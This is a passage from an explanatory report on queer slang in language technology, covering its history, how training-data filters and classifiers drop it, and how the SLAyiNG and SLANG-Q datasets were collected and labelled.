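# Queer slang and language technology: missing data, its effects, and how to build and test better resources

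## What queer slang is and how language models learn from text

Queer slang is the vocabulary that LGBTQ+ people use mainly among themselves. Some of it is unfamiliar to outsiders, but much of it consists of ordinary English words with a second meaning, which a reader or a program can misinterpret without noticing. For example, a comment under a pop singer's video might read "Mother has tea". Taken literally, it means that someone's parent has a hot drink. GCN's *How the term "Mother" became an iconic queer staple* explains that "mother" is also the title of the person who heads a "house", a family of performers in New York's Black and Latine ballroom competitions, and that pop fans now give the title to stars such as Beyoncé. "Tea" can also mean gossip or inside information, a sense that The Advocate traces to "T" for "truth" in Black drag and ballroom slang. With three senses of "mother"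 and two of "tea", the comment has six possible readings, all of them grammatical.

To recognize "mother" here as praise, a program needs the word's slang senses and evidence from outside the sentence, such as who is in the video and how the other commenters write. Linguists call choosing between a word's meanings sense disambiguation, and people fail at it too. In the 1980s, the US Naval Investigative Service learned that some gay men called themselves "friends of Dorothy". Its agents took the phrase literally and searched for a woman who did not exist, as Wallace recounts in *How ‘Friend of Dorothy’ Became Code in the Gay Community*.

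### Kinds of queer slang

Queer slang consists of words and expressions used mainly within LGBTQ+ communities, including reclaimed terms and special senses of common words. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) sorts 118 such terms by subject and by how speakers formed them. Its scheme, slightly rearranged, gives six main kinds.

| Kind | Example | Meaning | What can mislead a program |
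|---|---|---|---|
| Identity label | enby | a nonbinary person, from the letters "NB" | Older or more formal texts rarely contain the word |
| Idiom | throw shade | to insult someone subtly | The separate words do not add up to the meaning |
| Shortened form | ace | asexual | An "ace" is also an expert or a playing card |
| Altered spelling | kween | queen, usually as praise | The spelling matches no standard word |
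| Reclaimed slur | dyke | lesbian, when lesbians use it of themselves | Hostile speakers use the same word as an insult |
| New sense of a common word | bear | a large, hairy gay man | Most texts with the word are about the animal |

The kinds of slang overlap. For example, "ace" is both an identity label and a shortened form. A word can also have more than one slang sense. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "angel", which can mean a gay man or a feminine performer of vogue (the dance style of the ballroom scene) who moves daintily. Recognising "angel" as slang is therefore not enough to determine its meaning.

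Anyone compiling a word list must also decide what counts as slang. Denitto and Savoldi include the pronouns "ze" and "xe" and the label "bi", which many speakers would not call slang. Speakers also apply the word "slang" unevenly. The linguist Archie Crowley interviewed trans and nonbinary people in South Carolina. According to Elon University's *Archie Crowley’s article becomes most read in Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, the interviewees described words from Black trans communities, such as "sis", as "slang", and words from white trans communities, such as "demigender", as "new terminology". A compiler who follows common usage may reproduce that distinction in the data.

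A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves in a neutral or positive sense, so its meaning depends on the speaker. Veloso and colleagues, following earlier research, define a slur's ingroup and outgroup by its neutral equivalent. The neutral equivalent of "dyke" is "lesbian", so lesbians are the ingroup for that word and everyone else is the outgroup. By this definition, a gay man who writes "dyke" is an outgroup speaker, even though he is queer.

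The distinction matters because people judge the same word differently depending on who says it. Veloso and colleagues cite research in which readers were much less likely to consider a slur harmful when an ingroup member used it. But written text often doesn't show who wrote it, and members of a group disagree about which uses offend. Veloso and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how many members must object before a use counts as harmful.

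### Secrecy, recognition and the move online

Much of this vocabulary began as protection. In Britain, where sex between men was a crime until a partial reform in 1967, gay men could talk in public using Polari, a set of words that most bystanders did not understand. Polari was based on Parlyaree, an older slang with Italian roots used by travelling entertainers and market traders, and speakers added rhyming slang, Yiddish and words said backwards ("riah" for "hair"). The linguist Paul Baker, writing for Lancaster University (2017), gives the example "Vada the naff strides on the omee ajax", meaning "look at the awful trousers on the man nearby". A speaker could also drop a single word such as "bona" (good) into an English sentence to see whether the listener recognised it.

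Baker collected almost 500 Polari terms. He reports in Lancaster University's *Polari* that only about 20 of them were common to nearly all speakers, and that pronunciations, spellings and meanings varied between speakers. A complete glossary of Polari therefore describes a vocabulary that probably no single person had. Modern lists that merge several online dictionaries may do the same.

Polari declined after the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne* brought it to a mass audience in the 1960s and it was no longer secret. Legal reform also made it less necessary, and activists of the 1970s found it old-fashioned. When Baker surveyed 800 gay men in 2000, about half had never heard of it.

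Gay men used "friend of Dorothy" to find out whether a stranger was also gay. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Are You a Friend of Dorothy?* (2021), a man would ask another whether he was a friend of Dorothy, and move on if the answer was a puzzled "Dorothy who?" Some people trace the phrase to the writer Dorothy Parker and more trace it to *The Wizard of Oz*, but nobody has established its origin. Denitto and Savoldi call it a Polari expression, but Polari was a British vocabulary, and the glossary entry they quote places the phrase in the United States around the Second World War. Small errors like this spread easily between word lists.

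Similar vocabularies developed in other languages, each with its own way of disguising words. Waters (2026), in *When Queer People Communicated in Codes*, describes Lóxoro in Peru, whose speakers add syllables to Spanish words, and Swardspeak in the Philippines, which mixes Tagalog with pop culture. Speakers of Gayle, which arose in South Africa in the 1950s, replace ordinary words with women's names. These names change with fashion, so a word list from one decade can miss terms used in the next. A linguist whom Waters interviewed recalled that the word for crying was "Carol Burnett" in the 1960s, "Carole King" in the 1970s and "Kylie Minogue" in the 1980s.

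Scholars have also changed how they explain the slang. According to the encyclopedia entry *Language and Sexuality* (2021), the earliest authors thought its purpose was to keep a subculture secret and apart, whereas later ones stressed solidarity in a hostile society. Online, the words now spread far beyond the people who coined them, and they change publicly. Brown, Zimman and Todd (2025), in *Dynamics of Language Change*, studied an online transgender community and found that its most active users negotiated and enforced the norms that drove change. Text from such a forum may therefore reflect an active minority more than the whole membership. The University News includes the spelling "le$bian" among expressions that "defy algorithms", which suggests that some writers still conceal what they write, now by respelling words to get past software.

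### The dispute over "gay language"

None of this amounts to a separate language that all queer people speak. In a 2000 review of the research, the anthropologist Don Kulick argued that gay and lesbian language does not exist in the way scholars had imagined. Bucholtz and Hall (2004), in *Theorizing identity in language and sexuality research*, quote his conditions for claiming that it does: researchers must document how gays and lesbians use language, show that nobody else uses it in those ways, and define who is gay or lesbian.

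Polari does not meet the second condition, because straight people in the theatre spoke it and gay men taught it to straight friends. Baker's survey shows that it was not common to all gay men either. Kulick's objection is therefore strong against any theory that a way of speaking follows from a sexual identity.

Bucholtz and Hall reply that he asks for too much, because a linguistic form can point to an identity without belonging to it exclusively, and can point to several things at once. They cite research on American English in which a clearly pronounced "t" carries many social meanings, some of them contradictory, depending on the speaker.

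Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling text and speech, chose a broad working definition of queer slang. Veloso and colleagues define it as the "lingo, argot, or sociolect" of any LGBTQ+ community. A sociolect is a variety of a language tied to a social group. Denitto and Savoldi likewise use "queer slang" as an umbrella term for words, phrases and expressions that they associate with LGBTQ+ communities. Both teams cite Kulick's review in support, which is odd given what Kulick argues in it.

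The definition is still useful for choosing which words to collect, since that requires only evidence of where a word circulates. But it does not justify inferring that people are queer from the words they use. The word "slay" in a message is very weak evidence of whether the writer is queer, and a developer who used such words to detect queer people would be making the assumption that Kulick attacked.

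### Black and Latine roots

Queer slang is just as hard to separate from African American English (AAE). AAE has its own grammar and pronunciation, and most of its speakers are Black people in the United States. Queer slang is closer to standard American English and consists mainly of vocabulary, as Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Like Us, Hunty*. The two share words because much of the best-known queer slang comes from Black and Latine drag and ballroom communities.

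"Reading", for example, is a ballroom term for a witty insult that exaggerates somebody's flaw, while "shade" is an indirect insult that the target may not notice at once. Sapiens traces both to Harlem's early ballroom scene, where they helped Black and Latine queer and trans people toughen themselves against the outside world. Ballroom's houses and their mothers have a similar history. *Call her Mother* (Burga, 2024) reports that many people credit the first house to Crystal LaBeija, a Black trans woman and drag queen angered by racism in the drag pageants of the late 1960s. *The Ballroom Masquerade* (Robinson, 2025) describes how ballroom reached a wider public through the documentary *Paris Is Burning* and the television series *RuPaul's Drag Race*.

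People also dispute who deserves credit for these words and who may use them, but the problem for testing is the overlap itself. Denitto and Savoldi mark 29 of their 118 terms, including "slay" and "tea", as shared with AAE, fan communities or other groups. Leaving out every shared term would remove some of the most familiar queer slang, but keeping them confounds the results, because a system that fails on "shade" may be failing on queer slang, on AAE or on both.

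### How language models learn, and where slang can go missing

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given what came before. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers don't supply definitions, so the model learns that "tea" can mean gossip only if enough of the corpus uses the word that way.

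A model trained only on text where "tea" means the drink will favour "dress" as the next word in "She spilled the tea on her". A model whose training text also includes the gossip sense will give some probability to "ex".

Researchers can measure how well a model predicts a text from the probability it gave each token. A token with probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/4 counts as 2 bits and a probability of 1/64 counts as 6. Researchers add up the bits for the whole text and divide by its length in bytes (in English, roughly the number of characters) to get bits per byte, or BPB. A lower BPB means that the model predicted the text better, but it does not prove that the model could explain the slang or respond sensibly to someone using it.

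Slang can be missing from pretraining data because few people wrote it down in public, or because the filters that developers often apply before training removed it. The filtering process for Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, includes a hate-speech classifier, as Veloso and colleagues point out. If such a classifier mistakes friendly slang for abuse, the model may never be trained on the friendly examples. Even when a word like "dyke" is common in the corpus, a model will learn it as an insult if it appears mostly in insults. A model can sometimes work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the surrounding sentence or from a definition in the user's message.

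After pretraining, developers align the model, using further training and instructions to shape how it behaves towards people. Typically, they show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models compare its replies, and train it towards the preferred ones. Slang can be missing from this stage too. If the people who compare replies do not recognise a friendly use of a slur, they may reward a refusal or a lecture. The finished chatbot could then answer badly even if it learned the right meaning in pretraining.

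A toxicity classifier is usually a separate program that scores a text for abuse or hate, often from 0 to 1. Whoever runs it picks a threshold above which the text is hidden, deleted or sent to a moderator. The classifier learns from labelled data, which consists of examples that people have marked as abusive or harmless. If a reclaimed word occurs in those examples only as an insult, the classifier is likely to treat the word itself as abuse. Some filters use plain word lists instead, and Veloso and colleagues cite a study of English moderation lists that did not distinguish between pejorative and non-pejorative queer terms. Such a filter can remove a lesbian's post for containing "dyke" even if the site's chatbot understands how she is using the word.

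Developers look for faults like these by scoring a system on an evaluation set, a collection of examples with known answers. When slang is largely missing from that set, the score hides the faults. For example, if only 20 of 10,000 test sentences contain queer slang, a system that gets all 20 wrong loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, a drop that few developers would investigate.

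## What data exists and why there is so little

A developer can look up words such as "mother" and "tea" in several free glossaries. But checking a program requires real sentences labeled with the sense in which the word is used, and these are much harder to find. The two main collections, SLAyiNG and SLANG-Q, are less than two years old, cover only English and together hold about 4,400 examples.

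### Glossaries, word lists and sentences

The table lists the main resources on English queer slang. Some of the glossaries also cover other vocabulary, so for each glossary the table gives the number of slang terms that Veloso and colleagues or Denitto and Savoldi took from it.

| Resource | Size | Source of the material | What people have labelled | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSO, an ontology (structured vocabulary) of gender, sex and sexual orientation | 414 slang terms | Glossaries from medicine, biology and the social sciences | Definitions, synonyms, community | Open licence; no longer updated |
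| lgbtDB, the database replacing GSSO | 215 slang terms | Partly GSSO | Definitions | No copyright restrictions |
| Chew's Inclusive Terminology Glossary | 65 terms in its section on slurs and slang | One curated glossary | Definitions | Non-commercial use, with credit |
| Wiktionary's category of LGBTQ slang | 251 terms | Volunteer editors | Definitions, some communities | Free with credit |
| Lexicon Library.LGBT | 26 terms reused in SLANG-Q | Community glossary | Definitions, categories | Closed; archived copies remain |
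| Tint's word list (2025) | 57 terms | Made for a study of chatbot replies | No definitions | 46 terms reprinted in SLANG-Q |
| Lexicon of Ramesh and colleagues (2022) | 24 terms reused in SLANG-Q | Made for an audit of abuse word lists | No definitions | Reused terms reprinted in SLANG-Q |
| SLAyiNG, public part | 3,405 sentences, over 500 terms | Reddit, podcasts, film and TV subtitles | Slang sense, harm, whether the writer is ingroup | Public, for non-commercial research |
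| SLAyiNG, private part | 121 sentences | The same | The same; harm uncertain | On request |
| SLANG-Q | 1,024 examples, 77 terms | Urban Dictionary | Slang sense, harm, definition, category | Public |

These resources overlap, so their sizes cannot be added together. The four glossaries that Veloso and colleagues searched gave 945 slang entries in all, but only 695 separate terms and 90 variants. Of the 118 terms on SLANG-Q's full list, 70 come from the two research word lists. A developer who tests a system on several of these resources will therefore test some terms more than once.

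The sentence collections also cover queer slang less well than their size suggests. SLAyiNG has fewer than seven public sentences per term on average, too few to compare a system's accuracy on one word with its accuracy on another. In SLANG-Q, 612 of the 1,024 examples contain a term that queer speakers share with other groups, and a few frequent words such as "slay", "goat" and "bae" account for many of them. A system could score well on SLANG-Q even if it performed poorly on the vocabulary most specific to queer communities.

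Two errors in the SLANG-Q paper may confuse anyone looking for the data. Its introduction gives the dataset's size as 1,204 sentences, but its filtering figures (3,184 matches, minus 1,833 and 327 discarded) leave 1,024. The paper also describes SLAyiNG as unavailable, although Veloso and colleagues have released it.

The table does not include Homosaurus, a well-known vocabulary that libraries and archives use to catalogue LGBTQ+ material. Neither team lists it as a source of slang terms. It helps researchers find documents by subject, but its subject headings don't show how people use a word in conversation.

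### Data about queer people

Much larger datasets are about queer people but contain little of their language. The best known is WinoQueer, an English benchmark built from a survey of 295 LGBTQ people about the prejudice they face. It consists of 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A language model is counted as biased if it usually assigns a higher probability to the sentence about queer people.

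A model can do well on WinoQueer, which measures bias, and still be poor at predicting slang, so slang needs its own test. Veloso and colleagues tested small language models on both WinoQueer and SLAyiNG. The less biased models were slightly worse at predicting slang, though the correlation was weak enough to be chance.

Hate-speech datasets have a similar limitation. They contain many queer terms, but mostly in the mouths of people attacking the group.

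Other text was probably written by queer people themselves, but nobody has labelled it for slang. For example, Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, collected posts from 11 queer-themed or queer-friendly German servers on the social network Mastodon. They kept 2,208 posts and used them, together with newspaper articles, to train models further. Those posts may well contain slang, but a developer would have to find and label it before using it.

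### What researchers have worked on

The shortage partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on LGBTQ+ people and language technology in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing papers. They searched for ten terms, including "queer", "lgbt*" and "transgender", and got 3,864 results. After they read through these and removed the many duplicates and irrelevant results, such as papers by authors named Gay, 55 papers remained. They then added papers they knew of or found through other search engines, and 19 from the 2025 ACL conference, for a total of 86.

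One person read and classified each of the 86 papers, and a second person checked 11. They agreed on about 90% of judgements about the survey's main themes, so the counts below are a reasonably reliable description of these papers.

Pronouns were the most common subject, with 25 papers. Another 13 dealt with stereotypes and under-representation, and 12 with systems that mistake identity terms for slurs or treat them as negative. Only two focused on reducing bias in language models. Weber and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field react to existing systems, exposing their faults more often than they fix them or build alternatives.

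The survey also found little attention to where data comes from. Many researchers fill templates with identity terms, which is quick and can reveal crude biases but produces sentences that nobody said. The text classification datasets it describes are largely collections of hostile language, including dehumanising statements and anti-trans rhetoric. Few projects involved queer people in developing or evaluating their methods. Even in work on hate speech and toxicity, only 3 of 15 papers did.

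The survey's search terms were mostly names of identities, so the initial search could miss a paper on drag vocabulary or Polari that used none of them. Its statistical claims also cover only the ACL Anthology, and some relevant work appears elsewhere. The survey is good evidence that slang is a minor topic in mainstream language technology, but weaker evidence that nobody has collected it.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

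Data on queer slang is scarce partly from lack of effort and partly because the slang is hard to collect. The best-documented difficulty is that slang terms can also be common words with other meanings. When Denitto and Savoldi searched for their 118 terms in a collection of Urban Dictionary entries, 57.57% of the matching sentences used the word in an unrelated sense. The share would probably be higher in ordinary text, since Urban Dictionary is a dictionary of slang.

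Veloso and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their searches of Reddit, podcasts and subtitles produced 197,958 candidate sentences, most of them false matches. They then used a language model to narrow the pool and checked only 5,973 sentences by hand, so the 3,405 they published can't be used to estimate how common the slang is in the original pool. Labelling takes a lot of work because someone has to read the sentences. It takes much less for a distinctive word like "enby", since almost every match will be a real example.

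Ambiguity does not explain every gap. Of SLANG-Q's 118 terms, 41 had no usable example in a source of 185,795 entries. Some of these terms may have appeared only in the wrong sense or in harmful sentences, and others may not have appeared at all.

Some slang circulates in semi-private spaces where researchers can't or shouldn't collect it. Veloso and colleagues started with a community list of 792 queer-related subreddits (Reddit's forums) and kept 264 after excluding those that were private, invitation-only, inactive or for adults. These exclusions removed two-thirds of the list, but the figures don't show how many of the removed forums were private.

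Weber and colleagues suggest that some people may also use irony, camp or coded speech to keep software from classifying them. Some gaps in the data may therefore be deliberate. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because people who succeed leave little evidence to count.

Slang can change faster than people document it. Veloso and colleagues call their term list a snapshot. They left out "femme dyke", which people use to describe themselves, because they could not find a rigorous definition. Denitto and Savoldi added 13 terms to their list only after finding them in the sentences they were labelling. Those terms were not necessarily new, but the team had not found them in its existing sources.

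Older collections of abuse also become less representative. Weber and colleagues describe studies of English and Mexican Spanish Twitter posts which found that many derogatory words became less common while the overall vocabulary for queer people grew. All this makes it plausible that labelled data goes out of date quickly. But neither slang dataset follows its terms over time, so nobody can tell from them whether a collection stays useful for two years or ten.

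Platforms' access rules and copyright affect which examples researchers can gather and share. Veloso and colleagues worked within Reddit's limits on automated requests, and Reddit and its users keep the rights to the posts. For similar reasons, the researchers took only short excerpts from podcasts. Denitto and Savoldi chose their Urban Dictionary data partly because its licence allowed reuse.

Despite these restrictions, the SLAyiNG team gathered 114,596 candidate sentences from Reddit. The restrictions more clearly affect which kinds of slang end up in datasets, because researchers favour sources they can legally republish. Urban Dictionary contributors write examples to illustrate a word, which is not the same as using it with friends.

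Two of the glossaries in the table have stopped growing. The maintainers of GSSO no longer update it and are moving its contents to lgbtDB. When Veloso and colleagues copied GSSO and lgbtDB in July 2025, they got 414 slang terms from GSSO and 215 from lgbtDB. A researcher who used only lgbtDB at that point could have missed many terms.

Lexicon Library.LGBT had closed by 29 July 2026, weeks before Denitto and Savoldi presented SLANG-Q at a conference. They had taken 26 terms from it and modelled their categories on its slang section. The pages they cite survive in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and SLANG-Q preserves part of the content. Closures like these make it harder to check where a definition came from or to correct it. They do not explain why so few labelled sentences existed to begin with, since the archives mainly held definitions. Anyone building a new collection should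 save dated copies of its sources where their licences permit.

### What filters remove from training text

A different explanation concerns the filters that developers apply to web pages before pretraining.

The classic evidence comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Its makers started with an April 2019 copy of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and tried to keep only clean English text. One step removed every document containing any word on a list originally compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex", so a single mention was enough to remove a long article on health education.

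For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter removed about 8% of documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion), because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

They then calculated, for 22 kinds of identity mention, how much more often a mention and a removal occurred together than they would by chance. Mentions of sexual orientation, including "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", were the most likely to be removed, ahead of racial and ethnic identities. Most of a hand-checked sample of 50 documents contained the kind of material that the filter was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about marriage or dating.

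The results for dialect may matter more for slang. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to a variety of English. The word list removed 42% of documents assigned to African American English, compared with 6.2% of those assigned to white-aligned English. The model learned its categories from tweets and US census data, so it could misclassify individual documents, but the difference is large. Since much queer slang comes from Black communities, a filter that removes African American English probably removes some queer slang too.

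C4's other rules could also remove slang, even though they don't target offensive words. The makers dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark. The comment "Mother has tea" would be dropped if typed without a full stop, and "yas kween" would be dropped either way because it has only two words.

Researchers have found related problems in data newer than C4. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied four filters to a sample of 102,727 documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison leaves out sentences that passed every filter, so these figures are not the share of all such sentences that the list would remove. Another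 filter, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because it contained no words specific to trans people.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an error rate for the whole web. One flagged sentence that the students would have kept mentions a character who is a "blonde baby dyke". That phrase is queer slang, but the study as a whole tested mentions of identities, so its percentages may not apply to words like "shade".

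Other studies have found similar gaps. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English is often under-represented and misrepresented in modern open training corpora. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined DataComp, a collection of captioned images. It found that a filter, meant to keep captions that match their images, excluded captions with LGBTQ+ terms more often than captions with other identity terms.

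Filters that keep only documents resembling a chosen set of texts may be a bigger problem than filters for offensive text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that these filters removed between 11.2% and 44.6% of sentences, while a slur list and all the classifier-based filters each removed less than 1%. If developers choose polished writing for that set, the filter could remove a lot of informal language, whether or not it is offensive.

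Veloso and colleagues found a hint of this in the Dolma corpus. For each slang term with at least ten sentences in SLAyiNG, they compared the scores from Dolma's filters with how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted the sentences. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with prediction. Quality scores did: the model was worse at predicting terms whose sentences looked "low-quality" to the filter. (The paper says at one point that filtering leads to lower BPB, which would mean better prediction, but the correlation it reports implies the opposite.)

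This does not prove that the quality filter caused the problem. Unusual spelling and loose grammar could make a sentence harder to predict and lower its quality score, even if Dolma's makers had removed nothing. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without, and compare them on the same slang.

### Scarce labels, plentiful text

Even heavily filtered corpora are enormous, so a shortage of labelled examples does not imply a shortage of raw text. If a slang term made up one in every ten million tokens (an invented frequency), it would still occur about 15,600 times in C4, which came from a single snapshot of the web. SLAyiNG has a few thousand sentences because people had to read and judge them, but a language model can also learn from unlabelled sentences.

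A large model may therefore have learned queer slang even though there are few datasets about it. Its training text may contain a term thousands of times, from forums, fan sites and online dictionaries. But even a large corpus may not show the term in a useful context. Veloso and colleagues suspect that much of the queer-related text in existing corpora is hostile or written by outsiders.

Outsiders can check what a corpus contains only if its makers publish it. Dodge and colleagues released C4 for download and set up a searchable index, which they planned to host only until the end of 2021. Companies generally do not publish the training data of their leading commercial models. For those models, calling the data "plentiful" is an inference from the size of the web and how the models behave.

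Plentiful raw text also makes testing harder, because a model may have seen a test sentence from a public website during training. Dodge and colleagues looked for exact copies of standard test questions in C4 and found between about 2% and 54% of them, depending on the test. Urban Dictionary is public too, so Denitto and Savoldi tested whether models had memorised their examples. A builder can reduce the risk by having people write some new test sentences and keeping them offline.

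A new dataset can therefore help mainly by supplying judgements about which sense a word has, whether a use is friendly, and who is speaking. A few thousand well-labelled sentences would add almost nothing to the amount of training text, but researchers could use them to test whether a model has learned the right things from that text.

### Languages other than English

Most languages have little labelled data about queer people, and even less in queer slang. English appears in 66 of the 86 papers that Weber and colleagues surveyed, followed by German in 15, Italian in 10 and Spanish in 9. Twenty languages, including Tagalog, appear in one paper each.

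The Philippine slang Swardspeak illustrates the gap. Its speakers clip words, add affixes and borrow from English and regional languages. Zarei and Garcia (2026), in *Large Language Models Limitations in Representing Filipino Transgender and Non-Binary Identities*, reviewed 36 studies and found none in which researchers prompted a language model in Swardspeak. Linguists have studied the slang itself, but mostly among gay men and in small groups, such as one of 14 participants and another of 80. A word list drawn from such studies could miss words that lesbians and trans people use.

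Filipino does have tests for bias. *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) adapted WinoQueer, among other material, but several of the English labels had no direct translation. Filipino has no separate word for "straight", for instance, so the benchmark uses the ordinary words for "man" and "woman". The newer question-answering test in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) uses the local labels "bakla", "bading", "tomboy" and "lesbiyana". Most non-heterosexual men in the Philippines would call themselves "bakla" or "bading", including some whom English speakers would call bisexual, nonbinary or trans.

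Some of these labels count as queer slang under a broad definition. But the benchmarks test what a model assumes about a person described as "bakla". A model could avoid every stereotype and still be unable to follow a conversation in Swardspeak.

The German benchmark by Morch and Braun has the same limit. It contains translations of all 45,540 WinoQueer pairs and another 387 pairs based on the experiences of 103 queer German speakers. The added pairs are culturally specific, but they record what other people say about queer people, such as "Asexual women are just prudes" (translated from German). The benchmark therefore contains German identity labels but little evidence of how queer German speakers use slang among themselves.

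The translation did show how easily software can misread such labels. Google Translate rendered "queer" as "seltsam" (strange) roughly 8,000 times and "straight" as "gerade", which describes a straight line, roughly 10,000 times. Morch and Braun had to change 64% of the translated pairs, partly to replace English names with German ones. Translating a collection of English slang would probably give worse results, because words like "shade" and "tea" may have no equivalent.

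Weber and colleagues counted three papers for Dutch. The Dutch resource they describe is part of LiLaH, which labels words by emotion and also covers Croatian and Slovene. It may help a program judge the tone of a text about LGBTQ+ topics, but it is not a slang collection. Norwegian has an adaptation of WinoQueer with 283 sentence pairs about stereotypes.

Some projects study queer language more directly. Weber and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Chinese social media posts that looked at "lavender tongue", an older name for queer ways of speaking. Italian researchers' work on reclaimed slurs led to MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition on detecting them in several languages. A system that detects reclaimed slurs well could still fail on idioms and new senses of common words.

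The causes of scarcity in English may also be stronger in other languages. C4 includes only pages that a language-detection program rated at least 99% likely to be English, a rule that would probably exclude much writing that mixes English with Tagalog. Dodge and colleagues estimated that C4 has about one page hosted in the Philippines for every 1,000 hosted in the United States. That gap is very large for a country with tens of millions of English speakers, although hosting is a poor guide to where writers live because many Filipino sites use foreign servers. Developers working on Swardspeak may therefore lack raw text as well as labels.

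## Collecting and labelling real examples

SLAyiNG and SLANG-Q both started as word lists. Each team searched a collection of text for the words on its list, discarded the sentences that were harmful or used a word in the wrong sense, and published the rest. The teams made different choices at almost every step, which affects what a developer can test with each dataset.

| Step | SLAyiNG | SLANG-Q |
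|---|---|---|
| Term list | 695 terms from four glossaries | 118 terms from research lists, reference sites and the data itself |
| Source texts | 197,958 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles | 3,184 matches in 185,795 Urban Dictionary entries |
| Sense | A language model filters, then people check 5,973 sentences | One person checks all 3,184 matches |
| Harm | Harmful sentences removed | Harmful and vulgar sentences removed |
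| Author's group | Guessed from the sentence | No label |
| Check by the community | 33 volunteers | None |
| Result | 3,405 public sentences and 121 restricted ones | 1,024 examples of 77 terms |

### The term list

A dataset built this way contains only slang that somebody thought to search for. For breadth, Veloso and colleagues copied the slang entries from GSSO, lgbtDB, Wiktionary and the Chew glossary. From GSSO they took every category with "slang" in its title except a few, such as "drug slang" and "hotel slang", that were redundant or not about sexuality or gender.

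The glossaries often define the same word in almost the same way, so the team merged similar definitions. A program turned each definition into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. If two definitions of a term had a similarity above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum, the team kept only the longer one. For example, "A heterosexual" and "Heterosexual", two definitions of "hetty", scored 0.78 and became one. Two definitions of "fairy lady" scored 0.64, so the team kept both. One describes a feminine lesbian or a bisexual person, and the other describes the passive partner in a lesbian relationship. The method saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the longer definition is better.

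Before looking at any sentences, the team also marked 108 terms, about 16% of the list, as potentially offensive. These were mainly terms that a source described as slurs or derogatory, plus everything in Wiktionary's category for slang from the LGBT board of 4chan, an anonymous forum.

Denitto and Savoldi chose a much shorter list by hand. They took most of the terms from the two research word lists, leaving out 11 of Tint's terms that were vulgar or that queer people had not reclaimed. Another 35 came from Wikipedia, Lexicon Library.LGBT and Wiktionary, and the team added the last 13 while labelling sentences. Each term has one reference definition, which the two researchers could discuss and revise.

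Adding terms during labelling is a good way to find words that the glossaries lack. It also makes the list's coverage look slightly better, because a term found in the data is very likely to have a usable example there. SLANG-Q has usable examples for 77 of its 118 terms, or 65%. If all 13 terms added during labelling are among the 77, coverage of the terms chosen in advance is 64 of 105, or 61%. Builders should therefore record where each term came from.

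A long list of terms covers old words and those of small communities better, but many of its terms will produce mostly false matches. The National Library of Scotland's *LGBTQIA+ Slurs and Slang*, the part of the Chew glossary that SLAyiNG draws on, includes "bicycle", which was British slang for a bisexual person in the 1960s. Searching for it on Reddit today would mostly return posts about actual bicycles. A short list is easier to check, but it depends more on what its compilers already know.

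### The source texts

Reddit supplied 58% of SLAyiNG's raw sentences, podcasts 35% and subtitles 7%. For each term, Veloso and colleagues searched 264 queer-related subreddits and took up to 15 relevant posts from each, along with the first five pages of comments. They split this text into sentences and kept those of 4 to 30 words. They dropped any Reddit sentence that contained a link, a phone number or a username, was all in capital letters, or was mostly symbols.

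These rules remove advertising and some personal information, but they also remove slang. "Mother has tea" is one word too short, and "SHE ATE AND LEFT NO CRUMBS" is excluded because it is in capitals, which fans often use to show enthusiasm. Splitting posts into sentences also removes the surrounding conversation, so someone labelling "She really ate" may not be able to tell whether it is about a performance or a meal.

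The three sources provide different kinds of evidence. People who post in a queer subreddit are often queer themselves, although they may not resemble queer people who don't use Reddit. The podcasts came from 113 shows in the general category "Society & Culture", so many of the speakers may have no connection to queer communities. The subtitles came from films and television shows on lists with themes such as lesbian, drag or "campy". Screenwriters wrote many of those lines, which show how queer characters speak on screen.

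When the team selected sentences to label by hand, they balanced the three sources for most terms. For potentially offensive terms they favoured Reddit, because they expected more reclaimed uses there. This probably gave them more friendly examples of slurs, but it also means those examples mostly show how Reddit users write. The team lists the skew towards Reddit among the dataset's limitations.

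SLANG-Q's text comes from Urban Dictionary by way of *SLANG*, in which Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to test whether language models could understand slang newer than their training data. They selected terms added to Urban Dictionary after January 2022, then removed unpopular entries, sexual or hateful material and terms that a model already knew. This reduced 7,220 terms to 408.

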